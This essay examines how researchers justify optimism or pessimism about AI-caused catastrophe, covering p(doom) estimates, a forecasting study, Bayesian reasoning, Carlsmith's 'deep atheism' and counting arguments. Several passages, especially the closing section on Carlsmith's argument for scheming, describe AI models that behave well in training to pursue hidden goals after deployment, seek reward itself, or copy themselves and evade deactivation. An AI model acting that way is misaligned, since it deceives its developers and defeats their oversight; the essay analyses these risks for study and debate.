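# Should we expect catastrophe from advanced AI? How researchers justify optimism and pessimism

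## What it means to expect catastrophe

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction, or some other loss from which humanity never recovers. Well-informed computer scientists, philosophers, forecasters and security analysts who work on the question hold very different expectations. Many state their view as a "p(doom)", informal shorthand for the probability they give to AI causing such a disaster. Published figures run from 0.0000001%, recorded for one forecaster in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, to near-certainty if anyone builds superhuman AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold this second view, which *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* disputes.

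AI systems have changed quickly. In December 2026, the strongest models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, work as agents that plan, use software tools, and often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. The methods for controlling these systems' goals are still imperfect.

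That last problem is called alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend, or aims that are good for people. A system that faithfully serves a tyrant meets the first definition but not the second. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a badly specified objective can produce dangerous behavior without malice. They add that extra resources or continued operation may help a system complete a task even when it values neither for its own sake. Whether a given system would seek them for that reason depends on how it works and what constrains it.

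Scheming is a narrower worry. A scheming AI behaves well during training or testing so that it can pursue other aims later. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls it a "treacherous turn" when a system that looked aligned in training shows different priorities once it is deployed and capable enough.

Misalignment is only one way AI could lead to catastrophe. Grey and Segerie also list misuse, where people deliberately do harm with AI, and systemic risk, where the spread of AI through the economy and politics gradually reduces human control without anyone intending it. Someone who counts only misalignment will report a lower probability. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* gives a p(doom) of 2.6%, which covers only misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone. It adds about 8% for extinction or permanent disempowerment through AI by other routes, so the 2.6% is roughly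 a quarter of the risk the essay acknowledges.

### What counts as catastrophe

The sense of "catastrophe" that matters most in this dispute is human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, but usage varies a good deal. Grey and Segerie call a risk "catastrophic" if it affects around a tenth of the world's population but still allows recovery, with the Black Death as a historical example. They reserve "existential" for permanent harm. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves discusses four broad approaches to defining existential catastrophe, the first of which is extinction.

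Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three endpoints. In extinction, no living human remains. In irreversible collapse, people may survive but have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilization. In permanent disempowerment, humanity has lost all meaningful influence over where civilization goes and has no realistic way to regain it, though people may live in material comfort. Evidence for one of these is not automatically evidence for another. Even a terrible financial collapse or regional war would leave scattered populations alive, so anyone predicting extinction has to explain why every one of them would fail to adapt. Someone predicting disempowerment doesn't have to explain that or identify a sudden disaster, because people could lose their influence gradually by handing over decisions for decades.

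"Loss of control" also covers outcomes of very different severity. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes a strict form, which is permanent and affects humanity as a whole, from bounded forms that people can eventually reverse. The International AI Safety Report, which the playbook quotes, describes AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control." That description fits both a system that engineers cannot currently shut down and one that has caused human extinction.

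People differ most over whether disempowerment counts as doom. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) group extinction and permanent disempowerment together as the "extinction doctrine". But in an informal online poll, *Quick polls on AGI doom*, about 80% of the 21 respondents did not regard disempowerment as doom. The sample is tiny and self-selected, but it is enough to show that "doom" has no settled meaning even among people who use the word often. *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* points out that a person can therefore quote a low p(doom) while expecting a future that meets the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk.

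A project that Rosenberg and colleagues ran in April and May 2023 shows unusually clearly how much the definition of catastrophe can change an estimate, because the same people responded under different definitions. Eleven participants were specialists worried about AI. The other eleven were skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate prediction in forecasting tournaments. The main question concerned extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", meaning that for at least a million years either world output stays below $1 trillion a year or fewer than a million people are alive. A world in which AI systems hold all the power and billions of people live pleasantly under them would not count. A later question used a broader definition that also counted the loss of half the human population or a fall in average self-rated well-being below 4 out of 10.

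| What counts | By when | Concerned group (median) | Skeptical group (median) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or million-year collapse | 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | about 170 to 1 |
| Extinction, half the population lost, or very low well-being | 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | about 5 to 1 |
| The same looser list | 3023 | 40% | 30% | about 4 to 3 |

Most of the narrowing comes from the change of definition, and the rest from the extra nine centuries. The two groups still disagree about catastrophe, even though their figures in the bottom row are closer. That row includes slumps in well-being, from which people can recover, and the groups assign their probability to different events on the list. For extinction intentionally caused by an AI by 2100, the skeptics' median was 0.02% and the other group's was 12%. For a large fall in well-being by 2100 through human misuse of AI, the skeptics' median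 was higher, at 4% compared with 2%.

Even people who are worried about AI distinguish the probability of extinction from the probability of disaster. One reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a summary of the same project, agreed with most of the concerned group's estimates but thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general.

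*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) suggests that some of the disagreement about AI risk comes from imprecise terms, and cites the 250-fold gap between these two groups at the start of the project. Imprecise terms do seem to explain some of the disagreement among p(doom) figures that people volunteer in interviews and blog posts. But they don't explain this gap well, because both groups used the same written definition.

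Someone who gives a very low probability of catastrophe by 2100 may still expect serious trouble later. The skeptics gave a 12% chance of some outcome from the looser list between 2100 and 2200, and another 20% between 2200 and 3023. The concerned group gave 3% and 1% for the same periods. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Some participants added that this displacement need not be a bad thing.

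Estimates can also differ in whether they assume that advanced AI arrives. Suppose a person gives a 50% chance that AI far more capable than humans arrives this century, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it does. If only such AI could cause the catastrophe, the overall probability is 10%, and people might quote either 20% or 10% as that person's p(doom). Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty is conditional on somebody building such AI. The distinction made little difference in the 2023 project, where the concerned group gave an 88% chance, and the skeptics 90%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. Assuming that it does would raise the concerned group's estimate of catastrophe from 20% to about 23%, and the skeptics' from 0.12% to about 0.13%.

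Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, a chart of published estimates, warns that the figures are not strictly comparable because they differ in outcome, time horizon and conditions.

### How evidence changes a probability

Two people who agree on a definition of catastrophe, a deadline and a set of assumptions, and who interpret the evidence in the same way, can still disagree about how likely catastrophe is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, explains how. The rule is simplest when written in odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. For example, a probability of 10% is odds of 1:9.

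posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A person's prior odds on a claim are their odds before weighing some evidence, and their posterior odds are their odds afterward. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Two people can agree on how strongly a piece of evidence points to catastrophe, update on it correctly, and end up further apart in percentage points than when they began. When evidence is three times as likely to appear if catastrophe is coming as if it is not, each person multiplies their odds by three. Someone who starts at 10% goes from odds of 1:9 to 3:9, which is 25%. Someone who starts at 1% goes from 1:99 to 3:99, which is about 3%. Moving the second person from 1% to 25% would take evidence 33 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Three independent findings of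 the original strength would leave the first person at 75% and the second at about 21%.

Scheming is hard to test for because a scheming system might pass a safety test exactly as often as an aligned one. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and a pass wouldn't change the odds that the system is scheming rather than aligned.

Real forecasts show the same pattern, although the forecasters also read the evidence somewhat differently. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how their estimates of the probability of catastrophe would change if METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body, concluded by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves autonomously, acquire resources and evade deactivation. A skeptic under the pseudonym Blake would go from 0.20% to 0.22%, and Yael, from the concerned group, would go from 22.9% to 30.5%. By Bayes' rule,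 these changes imply that Blake considered the finding about 1.1 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and Yael about 1.5 times as likely. If Blake had used Yael's ratio, Blake's estimate would still have risen to only about 0.3%, so nearly all of the gap between them came from their starting estimates.

Blake's estimate was also unusually hard to change. Skeptics can start with a low estimate and still respond to evidence. The median skeptic would report 1.0% after such a finding and 0.1% without it, a much larger proportional change than Yael's, though 1.0% is still far below the concerned group's estimate.

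In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) reached a compatible conclusion by using language models to break down the arguments that guests made about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, the opposing sides disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about current facts. The arguments people make in public may not be the ones that persuaded them, but the finding is evidence against the idea that one side simply does not know the current facts.

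A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Lohn imagines a six-sided die with three faces in view, one bearing a star and two blank. Going by the visible faces, the chance of rolling a star is one in three, but depending on the hidden faces, it could be anywhere from one in six to four in six. Similarly, one person who gives a p(doom) of 25% may have solid grounds for thinking catastrophe possible but unlikely, while another may have almost no evidence in either direction, and just a little more against than for. Both estimates enter Bayes' rule as prior odds of 1:3. Lohn thinks the second situation is much closer to the truth about AI, where ignorance outweighs randomness, and wants analysts to report the strength of the evidence on each side along with the probability.

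### Three things people call a prior

So far "prior" has meant a starting probability. This kind of prior is relative to a body of evidence and need not be a guess. For example, the conclusion a person reached last year, from everything they knew then, is their prior when they consider this year's results. People arguing about AI also use the word, or the idea, for two other things.

A rule about who bears the burden of proof is separate from an estimate of how likely catastrophe is. A criminal court presumes innocence, so the prosecution must prove guilt, however many defendants are in fact guilty. *Big bang, low bar* argues that the bar for taking catastrophic risks seriously should be low. It criticizes the journal *Nature* for an editorial that dismissed the concerns of the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others as fearmongering, but takes no side on whether those concerns are correct.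 Several of the skeptics in the 2023 project gave catastrophe a low probability but also set a low bar for taking it seriously. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

The other is temperament, a general attitude to the world or to certain kinds of argument. It includes cheerfulness and gloom, but also subtler habits. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* describes "epistemological conservatism", a reluctance to accept strong conclusions from abstract theory without more directly relevant data, and suspects that it may be the main thing dividing machine-learning researchers over AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues saw a similar split. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the skeptics tended to distrust as a way of forecasting anything.

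Much of the disagreement over optimism and pessimism comes from confusing these meanings. A skeptic might argue that AI probably won't destroy humanity because nobody has shown that it will, which treats a point about burden of proof as evidence about probability. A worried person might make a similar mistake by going from "the stakes are too high to assume safety" to "we should expect disaster". In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a philosopher reports that when colleagues confidently dismiss AI risk, it is usually unclear whether they think the risk is negligible or think people should ignore it even though it isn't. Calling someone a pessimist for giving a 30% estimate describes their personality and doesn't address whether the estimate is right.

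A dispute about the burden of proof can also become one about probability and temperament. Both groups in the 2023 project accepted the burden-of-proof rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. But one group thought the extraordinary claim was that AI will kill everyone, after humanity has lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while the other thought it was that humanity will go on surviving alongside something smarter than itself. Applying the rule requires a starting probability, and each group's depended a good deal on temperament, on whether people trusted the slow pace of past change or an argument that this time is different.

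## Does seeing clearly mean giving up comfort in advance?

Some people are optimistic about AI because they believe that things in general tend to work out. In *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the opposite attitude, "deep atheism", his name for a basic distrust of both nature and intelligence as sources of good outcomes. His main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays shaped much of the early argument about AI risk.

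An ordinary atheist denies that a good God is behind the universe. A deep atheist also questions the other things people rely on as believers rely on God, such as parents, science, traditions or the power of reason. Carlsmith traces Yudkowsky's version to three sources: ordinary atheism, a determination to accept whatever the evidence shows, and a habit of assuming that things aren't good until evidence shows they are.

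### What following the evidence rules out

The writer and podcaster Julia Galef calls the second of these "scout mindset", which means wanting to see things as they are and not as one wishes they were. In *Interview: Julia Galef*, on the blog Noahpinion, she contrasts the scout, who tries to draw an accurate map, with the soldier, who defends a belief against evidence that might threaten it. She gives an example of her own lapse from February 2020, when she thought Covid very unlikely to disrupt the world, although several smart friends were worried. She had no good reason for this, and later blamed "normalcy bias", the tendency to assume that things will carry on as they always have.

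Yudkowsky noticed a similar assumption in himself, and *Beyond the Reach of God* (2008) describes a thought experiment he devised to break his own optimism. He first imagines a universe with a loving God, who might leave many prayers unanswered but would step in if a horror were bad enough. He then imagines a universe that runs like Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off depending on how many of their neighbors are on. The game's simple rules can carry out any computation, so in principle a large enough grid could contain living, feeling creatures. If one of them tortured the others, whether the victims were rescued would depend entirely on which cells happened to be on, because the rules contain nothing about fairness or innocence.

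Yudkowsky thinks the real universe is like the grid, and that many atheists forget this. They feel sure that a modern democracy would never legalize torture, or that no new technology could do enough harm to outweigh the good done by all earlier technology. They have clever arguments, but he suspects their beliefs really come from a feeling that something forbids such outcomes. He once felt that way about human extinction. His remedy is to picture at least one universe with consistent physical laws in which the dreaded thing happens. Anyone who can't do that, he writes, isn't "yet ready to argue probabilities." The exercise doesn't show how likely a disaster is.

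Carlsmith separates two kinds of claim that Yudkowsky tends to mix:

- **(a)** Nobody who follows the evidence can rule out an outcome because it would be too horrible.
- **(b)** Particular things, such as nature, institutions or intelligence, deserve only a certain degree of trust.

Claim (a) concerns how to form beliefs, while claims of type (b) are about what the world is like.

Bayes' rule makes (a) hard to avoid. A person who is certain that catastrophe won't happen gives it odds of 0:1, and zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so no accident, test result or argument could change that person's mind. Anyone who wants to learn from evidence therefore has to start with a probability above zero for every outcome that the evidence leaves logically possible, including the worst ones.

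This applies to religious people as well. Carlsmith imagines a believer who is 99% confident that a good God exists and thinks that, if not, there is most likely no God. That believer still has to allow a small chance that God exists and is evil, which the Christian writer C. S. Lewis came to fear after his wife died.

Claim (a) takes away only the comfort that depends on believing something because it is comforting. *3 healthier ways to cope with criticism, disappointment and defeat* (Galef, 2021) argues that plenty of other kinds remain. Some, like taking a deep breath, involve no belief about the world. Others come from true beliefs. When critics attacked Charles Darwin, or he discovered his own mistakes, he told himself hundreds of times that he had worked as hard and as well as he could. Making a plan also helps, because people feel less need to deny a problem once they know what they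 would do about it. People can also stay motivated without expecting to succeed. In the Noahpinion interview, Galef says that Jeff Bezos gave Amazon about a 30% chance of success, and that Elon Musk gave Tesla and SpaceX 10% each.

Galef's examples are mostly everyday ones, such as criticism, a lost job or a bad date, and she accepts that reassurance is much harder to find when lives are at stake. Carlsmith worries more about what the truth can do to people. According to the "Litany of Gendlin", a saying popular in Yudkowsky's circle, people can stand what is true because they are already enduring it. Carlsmith points out that people may be enduring a fact without yet knowing it, and that learning the truth has broken some people. Yudkowsky recommends these thoughts only to people who plan to confront a danger in which a single failure means death.

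Carlsmith also found some relief in hearing people speak candidly. Shortly after Donald Trump's first election, he attended a winter gathering of Yudkowsky's followers and friends, where the speakers told the audience that things might not be all right and that nobody knew whether they would be. He was grateful that they hadn't offered comfort without evidence.

### Why losing a guarantee doesn't make disaster likely

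A person who goes from certainty that humanity will survive AI to 99.9% confidence has fully accepted claim (a), and so has someone who drops to 5%. The claim also applies to pessimists, who can't dismiss a good outcome just because it sounds naive.

Carlsmith complains that Yudkowsky often treats disagreements about (b) as failures to accept (a). Yudkowsky writes, "You are not safe. Ever." This is true if it means only that reality could be as bad as the evidence allows, but then it gives nobody a reason to distrust teachers and institutions or to check everything personally. Such a reason would have to come from evidence about those particular teachers and institutions, and that evidence might be reassuring.

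Strong evidence is common. Most people aren't named Joe, Carlsmith remarks, but a single introduction is enough to learn that someone is. If one person in 200 is named Joe, every Joe says so when asked, and one in 10,000 other people would falsely claim the name, then hearing "I'm Joe" has a likelihood ratio of 10,000. That raises the odds from 1:199 to about 50:1, or the probability from 0.5% to 98%. People can also come to trust a parent, a court or an airline by watching how they perform. In principle, Carlsmith says, a scout could look around and end up 99.3% confident that all will be well.

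A good safety record can also make people too confident. Timothy Treadwell, whose story Carlsmith takes from Werner Herzog's film *Grizzly Man*, lived among grizzly bears for several years and felt sure that they wouldn't kill him. Eventually one killed and ate him and his girlfriend. The years without an attack were evidence that he was safe, but not enough to justify being so sure.

Deep atheists have looked at the evidence too, and their case is strongest on nature. Some wasps lay their eggs inside living caterpillars, and the larvae eat their way out. Old elephants starve when their last set of teeth falls out. Yudkowsky's brother died at nineteen, and Carlsmith thinks the essay Yudkowsky wrote about it is among his most powerful. Carlsmith finds Yudkowsky less convincing on the competence of human institutions, where the evidence includes the government's response to Covid, housing policy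 and the US Food and Drug Administration.

Even the evidence about nature needs checking. Yudkowsky once wrote that when the biologist Michael Wade bred beetles for low population, the adults took to eating eggs and larvae, especially female larvae. Carlsmith looked at the paper and found that these beetles ate fewer of their young, on average, than the control group. He found nothing about female larvae. However, a few of Wade's low-population groups did eat more of their young than the controls, while others stayed small by breeding less or developing more slowly.

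The wasps and elephants are good evidence that nothing in nature prevents terrible things, but much weaker evidence about what will happen when people deliberately build something, test it and can change the design. The record of human institutions is more directly relevant to that, and Carlsmith thinks people who follow the evidence can disagree about it.

Yudkowsky's pessimism also draws on the idea that few of the possible outcomes are good, so without evidence we shouldn't expect a good one. Carlsmith admits that his account of this idea is loose, and says such starting assumptions can quickly become irrelevant once people look at the particular case. They will probably stay relevant longer with AI than with parents or airlines, because nobody has decades of experience living alongside systems far more capable than people.

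Even a real danger doesn't always justify constant vigilance. In *Most people should probably feel safe most of the time*, Kaj Sotala criticizes an argument he has heard from people who worry about AI, that feeling safe is a mistake because it implies a belief that nothing bad will happen, when something bad always could. Sotala shows that the same reasoning would make feeling unsafe a mistake too, because it implies a belief that things won't go well, when they always could.

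Sotala compares a person's sense of danger to the readiness levels of US military units. At the highest level, everyone is in the vehicles with the engines running and the weapons manned. At the lowest, one soldier per platoon watches the radio and the turret guns, and the unit needs an hour's notice to move. A unit might have to fight at any time, but commanders don't keep it at the highest level all the time, because soldiers tire, engines burn fuel and other work stops. They raise the level when an attack is likely enough to justify these drawbacks.

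The same calculation applies to individuals. Someone with a 1% chance of being attacked each day would have a 97% chance of at least one attack within a year, and would have good reason to stay on guard. Few people outside war zones and abusive homes face anything like that. Staying on guard also makes sense only if alarm helps against the danger. Fear prepares the body to run, hide or fight, which is little use against a misaligned AI that somebody might build in the next decade. Work on that problem takes calm thought and rest, so Sotala thinks a person can reasonably feel safe while believing they might not be safe.

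Carlsmith takes up Sotala's point about the downsides and adds that, although every parent is fallible, a child gains from double-checking a parent's judgment only if the child is likely to do better.

One commenter on Sotala's post objected that some trust depends on ignorance. People who buy insurance, for example, feel protected until the company refuses to pay, and the commenter thinks the official response to Covid should have shaken everybody's faith in institutions. The commenter may well be right about institutions, but the objection is compatible with Sotala's argument, which is about when alertness is worthwhile and which someone could fully accept while putting the chance of catastrophe at 30%.

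### Would more intelligent minds have better values?

Someone who no longer expects nature to protect humanity might still hope that intelligence will. People often become kinder as they understand more, so perhaps a mind much more intelligent than ours would also be morally better.

Deep atheists reject this hope. They rely on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that high intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. In a lecture at Stanford in October 2024, Carlsmith gave the example of a chess engine, which won't decide that it should help the meek however good it becomes at chess. He also sketched how values might work, with one part of a mind classifying situations and another turning certain classifications into action. A designer could in principle connect any kind of situation to the part that drives action, so the mind could have almost any goal.

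Thinking harder about values wouldn't necessarily change them. A person who cares about other people might reflect on ethics and wonder whether it matters how far away those people live, while a mind that cared only about paperclips might reflect just as carefully on which bent pieces of metal count as paperclips.

The orthogonality thesis, like claim (a), removes a guarantee without making disaster likely. If a designer can give an intelligent mind almost any goal, a good goal is possible too. An AI system's actual goals depend on how people build and train it, and the chess engine example doesn't show what those goals will be.

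Carlsmith's deep atheist also makes a stronger claim, that minds with different values won't come to agree as they grow more intelligent. The most substantial challenge to this claim is moral realism, the view that there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone values. If such truths exist and intelligence helps to discover them, a sufficiently intelligent AI might discover that it should treat people well, just as it might discover a proof of a theorem.

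Carlsmith argues that moral realism has trouble providing this comfort if it places moral truths outside the natural world. On one version of this view, these truths have no effect on anything in nature, including brains and computers. That version makes no predictions that could turn out false, but it also gives no reason to think that human moral intuitions match the truth any better than the goals of a paperclip-making AI do, or to expect that AI's goals to improve.

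On a stronger version, reasoning leads minds to moral truth, and knowing that truth moves them to act on it. Intelligent aliens and AIs should then come to agree with humans about morality, as people expect them to agree about mathematics. An AI that set out to make paperclips would study moral philosophy, discover that friendship and beauty matter more, and change its behavior. Its developers could just make it better at reasoning, without the usual training that uses people's ratings of a model's answers to steer it toward good behavior. This would be very reassuring if true, but Carlsmith doubts that it fits a scientific picture of the world and says few moral realists would rely on it.

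Many realists prefer a position in between. They say that an intelligent AI would know what is right but might not care, much as people agree that they ought to give money to charity and then don't. This is easier to believe but no longer comforting, because an AI that knew it was wrong to kill everyone might do it anyway. It is also hard to tell apart from Yudkowsky's position, since he too expects very intelligent AIs to know what humans mean by "good".

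So moral realism can't offer a believable guarantee, though a realist might be satisfied with a lower risk. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance of catastrophe if greater intelligence doesn't bring better values, and no chance if it does. If they give the strong, motivating kind of moral realism a 10% probability, their overall estimate of the risk falls from 30% to 27%. To halve the risk, they would have to give it a 50% probability, which is a lot of confidence in a view that few realists would rely on.

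The AI would also have to discover the moral truth before it had the power to do irreversible harm. That truth would have to favor a future in which people survive and keep some control, and it might not. Carlsmith expects ideal moral reasoning to lead somewhere stranger than a list of familiar human goods. A future could be morally excellent and still involve a permanent loss of human control, which is one of the outcomes people call a catastrophe.

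A more modest realist might say that moral agreement tends to emerge among intelligent beings that have to deal with one another, just as separate civilizations might each invent counting. That is an empirical prediction, and it could be right. It would be most reassuring if AIs needed human cooperation.

Some realists argue that life would be meaningless without moral truths. Carlsmith answers that this is only a reason to want realism to be true, and that a scout should be suspicious of anyone who offers it as evidence.

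If minds with different values don't converge, two human friends might not either. Carlsmith says he hasn't yet heard an argument that all humans would want the same things after enough reflection. So anyone who distrusts AI but trusts "human values" to produce a good future is making a claim of type (b), which also needs evidence.

### How unfriendly is the universe?

The scientist and writer Michael Nielsen (2025), in *Notes on deep atheism*, agrees that the laws of physics show no obvious concern for human beings. But he calls himself an "optimistic cosmist", because those laws also let tiny physical systems such as people understand and improve their surroundings. Nielsen thinks people take this for granted because it is so familiar. We can easily imagine a universe that nothing inside it could understand or control, but in ours, living things maintain and reproduce themselves, and fairly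 simple theories explain a great deal. Immune systems, courts and military defenses each keep a small region safe. Several billion people can expect to eat enough, learn to read and live past 70.

Those facts are limited evidence for a more hopeful version of (b). Nielsen acknowledges that people could only find themselves in a universe friendly enough to produce them, so their existence alone can't show that friendly universes are common. The success of these safe regions so far also doesn't prove that they will last. Nielsen discusses Nick Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis, the idea that many civilizations will come across a technology that destroys them. If the hypothesis is true, the abilities that let people build safe places will eventually let them destroy themselves. Nielsen counts belief in the hypothesis as a form of deep atheism, and says that the prospect of superintelligent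 AI is testing his own optimism.

Despite their labels, he and Yudkowsky both accept that physics offers no protection and that people might create some. *Beyond the Reach of God* also expresses the hope that people can build "guardrails" in an indifferent universe and make at least their part of it fairer. Neither essay gives a probability that people will manage this with AI, though that is the important question.

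A different objection is that trust and distrust are feelings people have about one another, so someone who distrusts nature still treats it as a person, only now a bad parent instead of a loving one. On this view, a more thorough atheist would stop ascribing attitudes to the universe.

Carlsmith has a reasonable answer, because by "trustworthy" he means roughly that one can count on something to end up good. In that sense, people can trust a bridge or their own memory as well as a friend. Distrusting nature then means thinking that good results are unlikely when people leave it to itself. But the objection does apply to some of the looser language in this debate. Nielsen describes deep atheism as the view that reality is "hostile or indifferent" to human flourishing. An indifferent universe, unlike a hostile one, would not work against human plans. Yudkowsky believes the universe is indifferent,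 and after his brother's death he wrote that he did not think it was evil.

Nielsen also doubts that "friendly" and "hostile" are precise enough to test deep atheism as a scientific claim. Many mammals behave in friendly ways, but sharks show little that humans would recognize as friendliness, and amoebas even less. Humans may be judging the universe by a standard that comes from one branch of evolution on one planet.

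*Loving a world you don't trust* (2024), the final essay in the same series, explains how much of deep atheism Carlsmith accepts. He thinks that (a) is "clearly right", and that death, suffering and the brutality of nature are enough to undermine some kinds of trust in the universe, though people have to work out which kinds case by case. His best guess by far is that moral realism is false, but he is less sure of this than some deep atheists are, and he wants humanity to be able to notice and respond if he is wrong. Overall, he is "quite sympathetic" to the distrust of nature and of intelligence on its own.

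He adds that people can distrust something and still love it. A parent can love a five-year-old without letting the child handle the family's finances. Carlsmith quotes the writer G. K. Chesterton, who compared his acceptance of the universe to patriotism, a loyalty that grows stronger when the country is in trouble. This kind of attachment doesn't require a forecast, so claim (a) doesn't undermine it. Carlsmith also thinks nobody yet knows how much good the universe will contain, partly because some of it depends on what people choose to do.

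Carlsmith worries that deep atheism may lead people to decide that they have to control everything themselves, because they trust neither nature nor other minds. But in the Stanford lecture, he also warned against the wishful thinking of concluding that deep atheism is false, or that the risk from AI is unreal, just because believing in them could justify frightening behavior. He added that worrying about AI doesn't require deep atheism. A religious person can want to prevent AI from killing everyone, and much of the work is the technical task of learning how to build AI systems, understand them and predict what they will do.

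## Arguments from the number of possible outcomes

Yudkowsky's suspicion that few of the possible outcomes are good is a counting argument. People who make counting arguments consider an outcome likely because more of the possibilities lead to it. They have made these arguments about the future as a whole and, in more detail, about the goals an AI might acquire in training.

### Why a good future can look like a small target

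In *Privileging the Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky imagines a murder in Largeville, a town of a million people, where the police have no fingerprints or witnesses. One detective suggests they consider a resident named Mortimer Snodgrass because he could have done it. If every resident is equally suspect, the odds that Snodgrass is guilty are 1:999,999. The police would need evidence about a million times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent just to raise the probability of his guilt to 50%. The detective has skipped most of the work of solving the murder, which is narrowing a million suspects down to one, and Yudkowsky calls this mistake "privileging the hypothesis".

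Carlsmith thinks that Yudkowsky's pessimism comes partly from treating "things will be good" like "Snodgrass did it", an accusation against one of many possible suspects that is unlikely to be true unless there is evidence for it. People who believe in a perfect God can expect whatever exists to be good somehow, even when they can't see how. Without that belief, a good outcome is one particular possibility among a great many. An actively bad outcome is also a particular possibility, so the best guess about a random arrangement of matter is that it is neither good nor bad. But "Snodgrass didn't do it" is also a hypothesis, and almost certainly true, so the rule that a hypothesis is unlikely without evidence applies only to claims that are "particular" in some sense that Carlsmith can't pin down. He wonders whether "particular" just means "unlikely to begin with", which would make the reasoning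 circular.

The share of possible futures that would be good depends on how much a good future has to contain. Yudkowsky holds that value is fragile, meaning that a future missing even part of what humans value would contain little of worth. His *In Praise of Boredom* lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as qualities so important that losing any one of them would remove most of the future's expected value. Boredom matters because a mind without it might repeat its single best experience forever. *IABIED Book Review* (2026), a review of the book he wrote with Nate Soares, quotes his example for consciousness, in which an AI makes genuine discoveries but nobody is there to enjoy them.

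Fragility is a claim about how values combine. If the worth of a future is like a product, with one factor for each thing people care about, then a future missing any one of them is worth nothing. If it is more like a sum, a future missing one of ten equally important goods still has nine-tenths of the worth of a future with all ten. Yudkowsky's examples make the product view plausible for consciousness, since most other goods seem to need someone to experience them, but that view is less obvious for humor or music.

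Carlsmith uses a box of sand to show how much the answer depends on such questions. Someone shakes the box and guesses, before looking, whether the result is good. It almost certainly isn't if only a sandcastle counts as good, but it almost certainly is if anything except a sandcastle counts. Many people think the absence of suffering matters most, and since sand doesn't suffer, they would consider nearly any result fine. Carlsmith points out that suffering-focused ethics, which can look like the most pessimistic view available, is in this sense the optimistic one, at least until its supporters consider the actual world, which contains animals that can suffer.

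The shaking is the same in each case, so the difference in the prior comes entirely from ethics. When someone says that a good future is unlikely on priors, the claim partly reflects how strict their standard for a good future is.

Whether an outcome is a catastrophe, in the sense of extinction or a permanent loss of human control, doesn't depend on ethics. Someone who cares only about suffering might accept a lifeless universe, but it would still mean extinction. This definition also limits what the fragility of value can show. If people survive and run their own affairs but lose their sense of humor, the future may be much worse than it could have been, but it isn't a catastrophe in this sense. More possible outcomes avoid catastrophe than get everything right, though they are still a tiny fraction of all the possible arrangements of atoms.

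Even if most possible outcomes are bad, a bad one isn't necessarily likely, because the outcome won't be picked at random. Most arrangements of car parts aren't a car, as Carlsmith says, but people still build cars. A pessimist therefore also needs a reason to think that AI developers will be bad at bringing about the good outcomes.

### The counting argument for scheming

Any goals an AI model ends up with are a by-product of training rather than something developers write into it line by line. The model is a neural network with an enormous number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeatedly nudges these parameters in whatever direction would have improved the network's score. When the score grades a model's actions, researchers call it reward.

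Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) asks which goals a capable model might have by the end. Suppose the training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. It could earn high reward because it wants gold coins, because it wants something that nearly always goes along with them, or because it wants the reward itself. Or it could be a schemer, whose real goal lies beyond the current task. Carlsmith sets out the argument for expecting a schemer roughly like this:

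1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, such as gold coins or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because doing well in training is a useful step toward nearly all of them.
3. So more of the possible models that earn high reward are schemers than non-schemers.
4. So, other things being equal, SGD will probably produce a schemer.

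Step 2 holds only if scheming works. For example, if further training would change the model's goals however well it behaved, good behavior might not advance its current goals.

This argument is better than the one about car parts because it counts only the models that would pass training's selection. Even so, Carlsmith doesn't accept the move from step 3 to step 4, which he calls the strict counting argument. The move would be valid if SGD were equally likely to produce each of the models that earn high reward, and he sees no good reason to think it is. He compares it to guessing where Bob went for dinner by counting restaurants. Bob's area may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if Bob prefers Mexican food, he may well have gone to a Mexican restaurant.

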